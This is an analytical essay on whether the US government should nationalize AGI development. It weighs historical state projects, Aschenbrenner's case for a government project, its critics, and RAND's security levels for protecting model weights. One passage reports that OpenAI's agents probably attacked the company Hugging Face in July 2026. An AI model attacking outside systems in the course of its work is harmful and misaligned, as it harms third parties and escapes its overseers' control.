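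The bomb tests are even stronger evidence, and they bear on safety, which was Jennings's main concern. The AEC made the weapons, tested them, and told people living downwind that they were in no danger. In 1990 Congress set up a fund to compensate people who had developed certain cancers after living near the Nevada site. The commission's insulation from daily politics, which Hartley lists as an attraction, also made it easier to hide the danger. A private firm might have lied too, but a regulator would have had no stake in covering for it.

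### A year of government telephones

In most of these cases the government built something new. In July 1918, however, it took over the telephone industry, which private companies were already running. This is the closest parallel to nationalizing today's AI companies, but Erwin doesn't mention it. Michael Janson, a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, and the law professor Christopher Yoo describe the takeover in detail in *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013).

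Congress gave President Wilson the power to seize the telephone and telegraph systems if national security required it. Supporters described this as a precaution, and the law required any takeover to end once a peace treaty was ratified. Wilson used the power within a week. The Bell system, which AT&T controlled, was enormous for its time. A period document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* puts its physical value at about $1.2 billion.

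Wilson put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge. The Post Office had no experience running telephones, so Burleson left the companies' managers in place. He expected to dislike Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, but soon relied on him as a confidential adviser. Vail had worried that the takeover would make it impossible to raise money, but the president of Western Union had told him, "It's your salvation." AT&T got a contract that preserved its dividend of $8 a share and left the government with the risks. In December Burleson handed daily operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives.

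Burleson's control of the telephone system largely fit Stigler's theory that regulation serves the regulated industry. Burleson let AT&T charge the installation fees it had long wanted and raised long-distance rates by 20 percent. With a later rise in local rates, the increases came to roughly $50 million. He thought competition was wasteful, approved 34 mergers between competing telephone companies, and removed the leaders of a cable company that refused to combine with its chief rival. Janson and Yoo conclude that he did more than Vail to bring back the telephone monopoly.

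Few others were happy. Customers had expected lower prices once nobody was seeking a profit. Telephone operators in New England walked out in April 1919, and Burleson told them government employees had no right to strike. State regulators won injunctions against some of the rate increases, but the Supreme Court overturned those injunctions by eight votes to one. The system still lost money, and the Treasury paid the companies about $13 million to make up the difference. The government gave the wires back at the end of July 1919, against Burleson's wishes.

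One year is too short to judge how well a government can run a telephone system, and this was a year of high inflation. Burleson pointed out that telegraph rates had risen by 20 percent while other prices had doubled. His failures were also not the only reason Americans turned against public ownership. The historians John and Laborie partly attribute the change to a wartime Signal Corps project that improved the reputation of private management.

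Europe offers a longer test. Britain's Post Office took over the inland telegraph in 1870, and a court ruled ten years later that private telephone companies could operate only under its license, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*. The Post Office bought out the last large private company in 1912. Janson and Yoo report that state operators across Europe tried to protect their telegraphs from competition with the telephone, even where they ran both. In the United States, competing companies could test different guesses about how many more people would subscribe if the price fell, and telephones spread much faster. This contrast is probably the best historical evidence for the critics' claim that a state monopoly slows discovery. But a private monopolist with an old business to protect might behave the same way,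 so the evidence counts against monopolies in general.

The takeover counts against the critics in one respect, because the government returned an entire industry within nine months of the armistice, contrary to Higgs's ratchet. Janson and Yoo find this reassuring. They also note that the companies lobbied hard for their property, that the states were angry and that the public was paying more. A government AI project that made money, or that voters rarely noticed, might last longer.

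### Japan's bet on logic machines

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year program to build what it called Fifth Generation computers. Among precedents for a government AI project, it is the closest in subject. The ministry set up a central institute in Tokyo, and the large Japanese electronics companies lent it researchers. The researchers were to build machines with many processors working in parallel, which would reason by applying logical rules to stored knowledge and eventually converse in ordinary language.

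The ministry spent about $400 million. The researchers built parallel computers and trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. But ordinary commercial chips improved so quickly that specialized logic machines had little advantage, and few people outside the project wanted to write programs for them. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The program illustrates Hayek's worry better than anything in Erwin's article. Its leaders chose one approach near the start, building systems that follow rules written by people, and it was the wrong one, because modern AI systems learn from data. But the US Defense Department and private investors made the same mistake. The department responded with its own program, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade and missed its goals for machine intelligence. Investors funded firms that made rule-based systems and the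 special computers that ran them, and many of those firms collapsed in the late 1980s.

Nobody had forbidden other approaches, so a few researchers kept working on neural networks, the method behind today's models. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which the Canadian government helps to fund, supported a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton while the subject was still unfashionable. Polanyi would have approved of public money spent this way. But if the Japanese or American program had controlled all AI research in the 1980s, Hinton might have had to work on logic machines or find another career.

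### What the government paid for and others used

ARPANET is weaker evidence against government than Erwin admits. The Defense Department's research agency hired a private company to build the network's switching computers, and the first two sites exchanged a message in October 1969. Erwin counts 17 years of delay, from the start of planning in 1966 to January 1, 1983, when a common language first linked separate networks. Most of that time went into inventing the internet. He credits the business and academic outsiders whom the department had excluded, but Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn devised the common language with the department's money, and the department ordered the ARPANET to switch to it on the 1983 date.

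Private industry could have moved sooner, since the agency offered to hand the network to AT&T in the early 1970s and AT&T declined. Erwin is right that restricted access was a drawback, because many universities could not join and later government networks banned most commercial traffic until the early 1990s. The R Street Institute attributes the internet's success to entrepreneurs who were free to experiment. This fairly describes the years after the government opened the network, but those entrepreneurs built on research the government had funded for two decades.

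GPS followed a similar path. The Defense Department began the program in 1973 to guide its own forces and launched the first satellite in 1978. After Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised the signal to civilians. The military kept the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 because it worried about helping enemies. The government owned the satellites but left others to find uses for the signal, and private companies applied it to farming, shipping, surveying and, much later, ride-hailing.

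NASA carried out Apollo mainly by buying from private contractors, which received most of its budget. Grumman, for example, built the lunar lander. President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in May 1961, astronauts landed in July 1969, and the program cost about $25 billion. NASA's early orders for integrated circuits also helped create a private chip industry. The goal was very clear, but once NASA had reached it, people struggled to say what the program was for. The last crew left the moon in December 1972.

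On the podcast Practical AI, a former White House official said that the Defense Department had funded the early nuclear and space technologies, satellites and GPS without necessarily inventing them. The official called AI the first revolutionary technology in about a century to come from the private sector, but added that the government had paid for much of the field's early research. If so, the earlier technologies are weak precedents for nationalizing AI. No private company was close to landing on the moon in 1961, so Apollo displaced no one. A national AGI project would have to absorb, outbid or shut down companies already doing the work.

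### Is AGI more like a bomb or a telephone?

Seven cases can't settle much, especially when each side picks the ones it likes, but they support a rough generalization. Governments can build a defined object quickly when the science is fairly well understood, the budget is enormous and it is easy to see whether the thing works. They have a weaker record with technologies whose best form and uses are still unknown. Janson and Yoo reach a similar view from the telephone case. Frontier AI meets none of the conditions under which they find government operation works best, which are stable technology, well-defined risks and little need for new investment.

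Building AGI may still resemble Apollo. If the remaining work is to buy more chips and train larger models by known methods, a government could organize it, and the companies' lead in research would matter less. If AGI still needs an idea that nobody has had, or that only an unfashionable group believes in, the Fifth Generation is the better comparison. Success is also harder to recognize with AGI than with a bomb, because people may argue for years about whether a system qualifies.

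Once it exists, AGI would look much more like the telephone or the internet. Its value would depend on millions of people finding uses for it, and no government has been good at predicting such uses. One compromise would be to treat AGI like GPS, with the state owning the central system and letting everybody use it. But the state would then give up much of the control it wanted from ownership. The more dangerous AGI is, the more its managers would have to restrict access and keep secrets, and the more the project would resemble the Atomic Energy Commission.

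Erwin's reply therefore works best against people who expect nationalization to produce better AI or spread its benefits faster. Jennings worried mainly about danger, and someone who shares that worry may accept slower progress in exchange for control, or even welcome it. To persuade them, critics would have to show that a state monopoly would be less safe than private companies. The AEC's conduct in Nevada and the spies at Los Alamos are better evidence for that than electricity prices are.

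## The security case for a government project, 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him from a team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He says he was dismissed after sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the details, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's review of his record. He now runs an AI hedge fund (Fortune, 2026), so he has a financial interest in how people expect AI to develop. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits his essay with bringing the idea of a national project from Silicon Valley into the mainstream.

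The essay's fourth part, *The Project*, predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Together with two earlier chapters, it rests the case for one on five premises:

1. Superintelligence will decide which countries have military power.
2. Private laboratories cannot protect it from a major state's spies.
3. No chief executive should command such a weapon.
4. Companies racing each other will cut corners on safety.
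5. Only a state can stop the technology from spreading to hostile governments and terrorists.

### How the argument works

Aschenbrenner (2024) expects hundreds of millions of copies of AGI to automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in one year. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he supposes that the resulting systems would then make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would match the 20 to 30 year technological lead that he thinks the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 in a ground war that lasted 100 hours.

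The comparison with Iraq holds only if factories can turn new designs into weapons nearly as fast as AI can invent them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to make this possible, though he admits that unknown frictions could slow production. His boldest claim is that the leading country could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, using better sensors and swarms of tiny drones to find its submarines and missile launchers. If he is wrong about that, a country that fell behind could still deter an attack, and superintelligence would be very important but not decisive.

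The second premise comes from *Lock Down the Labs*, which describes two things worth stealing: the model weights and what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, the methods for building the next model. He says thousands of people at the laboratories know the most important secrets, and that there are almost no background checks. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, also finds know-how far harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

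Aschenbrenner grants that companies could fix the basics themselves, and cites trading firms that protect secrets a rival could learn in an hour's conversation. But he doesn't think any company could withstand China's full espionage effort. He argues that only a government can threaten leakers with prison or draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA). His main support is one unnamed security expert, who thought that China could probably steal the model weights even after a private crash program to improve security. But his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

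Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive's control of superintelligence to command of a private army. He thinks whoever ran the winning company might be able to overthrow the government, and would need no help from employees because AI would have replaced most of them. He would put superintelligence under an official chain of command instead. He also suggests having the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president did not know about.

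On safety, Aschenbrenner argues that developers may at some point need to stop for several months to find out whether they can control the next system. A company that stopped alone could lose its place to a rival, so it might carry on. A country could stop for that long and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. He doubts that regulation would be fast enough, because the situation would change every week and the evidence would be ambiguous. He isn't confident that a government project would handle this competently either.

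To stop superintelligence from spreading, Aschenbrenner wants democracies to pool their work, as Britain and the United States did on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, and American power would enforce the bargain. He dismisses a treaty with China as fanciful because each side would be too tempted to break it when a lead of a few months could bring a permanent advantage. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* objects that nuclear controls worked because states could control uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone who gets hold of model weights can copy them endlessly. Controlling advanced chips is a partial substitute, but running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one.

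### What each premise supports

Aschenbrenner presents these premises as a case for a single project, but they support different kinds of state involvement. The government could help private companies with security, dictate what they build and how anyone uses it, or merge them.

| Premise | Security help | State command | One merged project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence decides military power | Yes | Yes, over military uses | Only if pooling makes research faster |
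| Spies will steal it | Strongly | Only over security rules | Weakly; there are fewer sites to guard, but one leak loses everything |
| No chief executive should command it | Only against rogue employees | Strongly | No; one government can command several laboratories |
| Racing firms will cut corners | No | Yes, over the pace of work | Strongly |
| Only a state can stop its spread | Yes, against theft | Yes, over exports and publication | Weakly |

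Aschenbrenner says that security alone is "in some sense" enough to require a government project. He lists measures such as isolated and guarded data centers, vetted staff, secure rooms for researchers and constant test attacks by the NSA, but private defense contractors already accept many rules of this kind without merging or letting officials choose their research methods. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that protection against the most capable states could take five years of research that companies have little incentive to fund. It proposes a public-private partnership. Tabarrok goes further in *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, saying that keeping national secrets does not require large-scale nationalization.

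The fear of private armies is a better argument for state command, but it doesn't justify limiting the work to one laboratory. The United States has had two competing laboratories designing its nuclear weapons since 1952, both answering to the same government. A similar arrangement for AI would keep some of the competition that Hayek valued, though officials would still decide who could take part.

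Only the argument about racing clearly favors a merger, and a merger would end the race between American companies but not the race with China. Aschenbrenner wants to win that race. The government could instead let the companies agree to slow down together, or order them to. Either would be a much smaller intervention, and the case against it depends on his claim that no regulator could act fast enough.

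The premises also depend on one another. If China steals the weights, the United States loses its lead, and with it the time for caution and the power to enforce non-proliferation. If superintelligence isn't militarily decisive, the other premises support security rules and regulation but hardly a wartime project. Critics therefore gain most by disputing the claims about military power and espionage.

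### A prediction and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive." He predicts that the government will take charge of AI development, whether or not it should. He compares the situation to late February 2020, when he saw the pandemic coming while officials were telling New Yorkers to go to the theater. Within weeks, Congress had approved spending equal to more than a tenth of annual GDP. Work on the atomic bomb also began slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 at first, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941. Aschenbrenner expects officials to be just as slow about AI until something frightens them, perhaps an AI system that hacks critical infrastructure or the discovery of Chinese spies in AI labs.

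Libertarians can accept this prediction without welcoming it. Higgs thought governments gained power in emergencies, and he meant it as a warning.

Aschenbrenner recommends a government project as the least bad option. He writes that there are "no good options here" and that perhaps nobody is up to the task, but argues that if a project is inevitable, an early start is better than a scramble during the crisis. This follows only if the project is inevitable, because preparing for a project that is merely likely could make it more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a similar objection to the whole essay, arguing that its talk of national survival helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims only to describe.

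### What he says to libertarians

A year earlier, Aschenbrenner already saw AGI as a weapon but did not yet support a government project to build it. He argued with Tyler Cowen at a conference in 2023 and followed up with *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. Cowen had said that nobody could predict whether AI would be catastrophic, and he leaned toward going ahead with its development. Aschenbrenner replied that AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever made, that the United States must beat China to it, and that nobody yet knew how to control it reliably. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent over the next 20 years.

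His remedy in 2023 was nonetheless mostly private. He wanted billion-dollar research programs on controlling AI, which he said need not rely on "dysfunctional government." Laboratories would let independent auditors test their models and promise not to release dangerous ones. He distrusted regulation partly because people like Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, would be writing it. If auditing worked, the government might later make it compulsory for companies that refused.

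Aschenbrenner once thought that AGI could be a decisive weapon and still stay in private hands. In 2024 he explained that he had applied his usual faith in the private sector to AGI until he joined a laboratory and saw how it worked. His change of mind makes his support for a government project more credible than it would be from a lifelong advocate of central planning. But his conclusion depends heavily on how badly a few companies were run in 2023 and 2024, and those companies could improve.

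In *The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner responds to libertarians mainly with an analogy. He imagines a "true libertarian" who would let Elon Musk and Sam Altman have their own nuclear arsenals, and expects few people to agree. He says societies decided long ago that elected governments should control the strongest weapons, and that this freed people from constant private warfare. Nozick's case for a minimal state rests on much the same idea. The analogy works if superintelligence is mainly a weapon, but if it is mainly a way of doing intellectual work, giving the government exclusive control is more like nationalizing every office than nationalizing nuclear weapons.

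He next appeals to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-tested institutions over newly designed ones. American courts, elections and military traditions have restrained the government for more than two centuries. OpenAI's special structure, by contrast, failed its first test in November 2023, when the nonprofit board fired Altman, about 700 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The contrast is fair but incomplete. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that Burke also distrusted sudden, sweeping change, which would include a crash program to merge an industry in peacetime.

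The Burkean argument has a more serious problem. Aschenbrenner lists generals' ability to refuse illegal orders as one safeguard, yet he warns elsewhere that robot soldiers would always obey. Old institutions might not restrain a government that no longer needed people to carry out its orders.

Some libertarians would rather publish the models so that nobody has a monopoly. Aschenbrenner replies in a footnote that publication would give terrorists and the Chinese government the same superintelligence for free, and that the Chinese government could then build more data centers and take fewer precautions. He compares open-sourcing everything to having no government at all, which he thinks is more likely to end in tyranny than in freedom. He would still allow the release of models a couple of years behind the frontier.

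Finally, he expects a competitive private market in civilian uses of superintelligence once the danger has passed. He gives two precedents. Boeing built bombers for the military and then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner, which it sold freely. Companies also ran nuclear power stations while the government kept control of the bombs.

The promise is weaker than the examples suggest. Congress waited until 1954 to let companies own reactors, and Aschenbrenner doesn't say who would decide that the danger from AI had passed. An airliner needs extensive rebuilding before it can do a bomber's job, but a superintelligent system that designs medicines might also design biological weapons. A government that kept the military uses for itself would therefore have to keep supervising the civilian ones.

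### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar-sounding recommendation. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, 2024, made 32 recommendations and listed ten as priorities. The first priority was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve members voted for the report.

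The proposal is much milder than its name. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and to fund those contracts. It also asked for a "DX" rating for the AI industry's supplies, the highest priority under the system that carries out Title I of the Defense Production Act. Neither measure would merge the laboratories, give the state shares in them or forbid anyone to compete. The recommendation mostly combines government purchasing with compulsory contracts, and a libertarian could object to the cost and to some orders being put ahead of others without calling it nationalization.

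It also rests mainly on the first of Aschenbrenner's premises, that whoever leads will gain a great advantage. The Commission's chapter on AI, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), found that the United States already led the world in AI models. It attributed some of China's difficulties to "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system," although it credited state support with clear advantages in batteries and electric vehicles. Those findings fit the record of earlier state projects fairly well, but they are an odd basis for a Manhattan Project in a field where private American companies were ahead.

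### The forecasts two years later

Some of the dates Aschenbrenner gave for his predictions have passed. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that the best model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from about 60 percent when he wrote to 94.3 percent by May 2026. *How did Leopold do?*, a March 2026 check carried out largely by an AI model, found investment ahead of his forecasts and test scores about where he expected them. It found AI revenue somewhat behind, but revenue has grown so quickly that this finding may be out of date.

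He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He was right about the spending, but so far companies have paid for it. The five largest American cloud companies were on course to invest about $800 billion in 2026 alone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*. Data centers are still much smaller than the trillion-dollar cluster he had in mind, which he thought would need 100 gigawatts. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the planned capacity of the Abilene site in Texas, which serves OpenAI and Microsoft, at 2.1 gigawatts.

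His political forecasts have done badly. By May 2026 the AI laboratories had not merged and the democracies had formed no coalition. The government had moved in the opposite direction on China. It scrapped one set of chip export limits in 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell more advanced chips there in return for a 25 percent charge. A presidential order of November 2025 compared its AI science program, run through the national laboratories, to the Manhattan Project, but it left the companies alone. President Trump has since reportedly ruled out nationalizing them.

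Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China by mid-2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading laboratory, but the claim alone doesn't prove it. A strong Chinese model wouldn't prove theft either, because developers can also learn from published papers and from studying a rival's products.

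Several of Aschenbrenner's predictions are not yet due. He expected officials in Washington to become frightened in 2026 or 2027, the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. He also predicted alarming demonstrations, and OpenAI's finding that its agents had probably attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 comes close to one. Two years of inaction don't refute him, since governments also acted late in 1941 and 2020, but they do suggest that officials can watch AI advance about as fast as he predicted without deciding to take it over.

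The government's slow response weakens his prediction but not his recommendation. If his premises are true, private companies are approaching superintelligence without the protection he thought essential, and the model weights will already have been stolen if the government waits until the last moment to step in.

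## Whether private developers can keep their secrets and their lead, 2024 to 2025

Maxwell Tabarrok replied to Aschenbrenner in July 2024, a month after *Situational Awareness* appeared, with *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a post on his blog *Maximum Progress*. Tabarrok accepts that computing power, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI will each grow about a hundredfold. He also accepts that the result will be AI that can automate all intellectual work, and that armies will depend on it. He disputes only that the government will therefore take over the laboratories.

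### Secrets at the end of the production line

Tabarrok points out that Aschenbrenner's premises also apply to electricity, which spread quickly, gave the countries that had it an enormous advantage over those that didn't, and became essential to war. By the same reasoning, governments should have sent their electrical engineers to a guarded site in the desert, but they left most of the work to private companies.

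Tabarrok argues that a government can usually keep a weapon secret without controlling everything that goes into it. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a country with plenty of both still can't build one without the right blueprints and engineers. So the government leaves the early steps of production open and private, and guards only the last few. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the state oversees nearly the whole supply chain and is the only customer.

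Whether AGI is more like the bomb or more like electricity depends on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a military tool. Tabarrok draws his evidence from Aschenbrenner, who wrote that new models are "hobbled" until someone gives them extra software and information. On a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent. With the software of Devin, an AI programming tool, it solved between 14 and 23 percent, and Devin's makers didn't need a model of their own. The Pentagon could likewise buy a model on the open market, combine it with secret data and tools, and keep only the data and tools secret. Tabarrok calls this "intelligence on tap." He grants that if AGI were a single machine that could carry out any command, governments would fight hard to keep it from everyone else.

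The history is more mixed than he suggests. Britain nationalized its electricity supply in 1948 and most of its steel industry in 1951, and the US Army still owns plants that make military explosives, though contractors run them. But governments did not take over power stations and steelworks to keep them secret, so his main point holds.

Theft is a more serious problem for the argument. Someone who copies model weights gets the capability itself and can run as many copies as his chips allow, whereas someone who steals electricity gets only what he uses. Copying the weights also avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

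Lacking software like Devin's would not hold a thief back for long either, since a Chinese ministry could write it if a startup could. Developers have also since trained into their models much of the ability that Devin's software had to supply in 2024, so a thief would now get that ability with the weights.

Someone who stole a model's weights would not get war plans, data from American sensors or chips with them. *America's Superintelligence Project*, the 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, points out that a country with more chips could still get better results from the same model by giving it more computing power.

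Tabarrok's argument is therefore convincing against nationalizing chip factories, data centers and the thousands of companies that put AI to use. It is much weaker against nationalizing the laboratories, because what is most worth guarding is created there, midway through production, on a private company's computers, before the military has it.

### Opponents of a merger who want more government

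Two of the most careful arguments against a single project come from people who are not libertarians. One is *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, which Chessen and Martell (2025) wrote for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Chessen, a former diplomat, was then a fellow at RAND. Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer before joining the software company Cohesity.

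They want a huge federal program modeled on Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project. By their figures, each of those programs cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, which would now be $100 billion. The money would pay for AI education, help for small businesses, public data, new power stations and research into methods that companies neglect.

They object mainly to the Manhattan Project's secrecy. They think people would distrust an AI that the military had built in secret, as many came to distrust nuclear power, which by their count has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They also doubt that America would win a contest to build giant projects. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its power generation five times as fast as America.

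Finally, they say it is too late to lock up the knowledge, because the methods behind today's language models have spread around the world since 2017. That is true of the basic design, but the laboratories keep their newer methods secret, and a spy would be after those. Chessen and Martell also want the government to help protect the models, which they thought might cost $100 billion each to train by 2027. Libertarians can use their case against secrecy, but they can hardly accept their remedy.

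*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a more systematic comparison from Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should handle very capable AI. The paper accepts government powers that most libertarians would reject, such as making the leading company sell its rivals the weights of its older models. It is labeled a rough research note, and it concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

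A merger would end the race between American companies, which was Aschenbrenner's best argument for one. Forethought expects a smaller benefit than he does, because teams inside the project might still race each other and regulation could slow several companies without a merger. Rivalry also has good effects, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

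Nationalization might lengthen the American lead over China by pooling computing power, but the added bureaucracy might shorten it. China might respond by merging its own laboratories or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified nationalization as a race against China would also find it harder to stop for safety, even with a comfortable lead.

Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. It argues that if several companies build AGI, each has experts who could detect if a rival's system secretly served its owner, and a reason to expose it. The companies also have to sell their best systems to compete, which gives everyone else access. A single project would have no competitor to expose it and little reason to sell its systems. Its designers could add oversight and let private firms sell its models, but these protections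 would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival," so whoever ran the project could abandon them later.

This is close to Hayek's argument about planners, but Forethought doesn't rely on his distrust of regulation. Its alternative to a merger depends on a government that can regulate several companies well and make them secure. Forethought admits that both arrangements need a competent government to go well, and that the gap between good and bad versions probably matters more than the number of projects. A libertarian who expects the government to regulate badly therefore can't accept the whole argument.

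### What it takes to guard a model

Both Forethought and Aschenbrenner make assumptions about how well a private company could protect its weights. This protection is usually measured with five security levels that RAND defined in 2024, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
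|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary cloud services and two-step logins |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access, a program to detect insiders, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
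| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Weights are in one respect easier to guard than most secrets, because the files are enormous. If a developer limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, which is plenty for sending text to customers, a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail or interfere too much with legitimate work.

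The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major power. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. A company can keep a stored copy of its weights offline, but the copy customers use has to stay online. RAND called for research into special hardware that would let a company serve customers at SL5.

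This is a problem for Tabarrok's view as well as for the companies. If AI is to be an input to thousands of products, many people need constant access to the model, and the strongest protection would hinder that access.

The methods for building the next model are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to cover them. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so a few stolen ideas could be worth a great deal. An employee can reveal one in conversation, at a conference or by leaving a screen visible. The experts consulted for the paper were more worried about people than about hacking. However, the main exercise had only 20 participants, and the ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

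The first two levels need little more than good practice, and the RAND team thinks most leading developers may already meet them. It compares SL3 protection for ideas to the current practice of security-conscious defense contractors. Above SL3, the measures start to change how people live and work, and the main defense is to split the research into compartments so that no single employee knows everything. At SL5, nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The RAND team admits that this is particularly difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas. Polanyi would have objected that compartments keep researchers from seeing and building on one another's work.

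### How exposed the laboratories are

The Harrises' report is the most alarming public account of security at the laboratories. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former intelligence officers, special forces operators and laboratory staff. One researcher said colleagues joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on all of its work.

A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone access the company's most valuable model weights and copy them undetected. He said the company left them open for months after the security team and managers learned of them, and he didn't know whether anyone had ever fixed them. The report also describes a data center worth about $2 billion where a special forces operator thought an attacker could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's security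 lead said repairs would take at least six months. Simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

If China copied an American company's newest weights, the company would lose its lead in training, and China would still have its own research budget to spend on improving the stolen model. The researchers the Harrises interviewed thought that some single ideas could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes.

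Readers can't check most of this because the sources are largely anonymous and the report is heavily redacted. Some of the interviewees also come from professions that tend to see threats. The report assumes, without proof, that China knows every algorithmic secret the American laboratories have. Some of its own evidence points the other way. It notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek combined three fairly simple techniques to make its training more than ten times as efficient, and then published them. An American company with perfect security could still lose its lead to a rival that developed its own techniques.

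The documented cases are less dramatic but still serious. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology, and the public learned of it only a year later. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while working with Chinese companies. According to RAND, at least one leading model of its time, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly onto the internet. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak required a foreign intelligence service.

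The Harrises report that security had improved somewhat by 2025 but remained far from adequate against a major state. One expert told them that reaching even SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years and a massive investment. He thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centers, because nobody could rebuild the existing ones to that standard. The evidence is good enough to accept that the laboratories were vulnerable in 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't establish how much China took or that a government project would have lost less.

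### The government's own losses

The government's record of keeping secrets since 2013 is discouraging, though the argument for a government project assumes that it keeps them better than private developers do. In June 2013, journalists began to publish files from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency in Hawaii. A House committee later said he had taken more than 1.5 million documents.

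In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had copied the background investigations of 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing material on the CIA's in March 2017. In 2023 investigators found that Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had been posting secret reports in an online chat group.

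The NSA's hacking tools are the closest parallel to model weights, because whoever copied them had the full capability. In May 2017, hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Russian military hackers used the same tool a month later. The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tool.

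The 2015 theft raises a different problem for state protection. Employee vetting is a large part of what the state would add to a private laboratory's security, and the hackers stole files that government vetting had produced.

None of this proves that companies keep secrets better. We can't tell from famous leaks how many secrets agencies kept, and national security experts told RAND that most of the state-backed attacks they knew of never became public. Snowden was working for a private company, Booz Allen Hamilton, at the time of his leak. In 2023 Chinese hackers read American officials' email with a key they had stolen from Microsoft. But these cases and the Soviet spying at Los Alamos make it hard to believe that changing a laboratory's owner would be enough to secure it.

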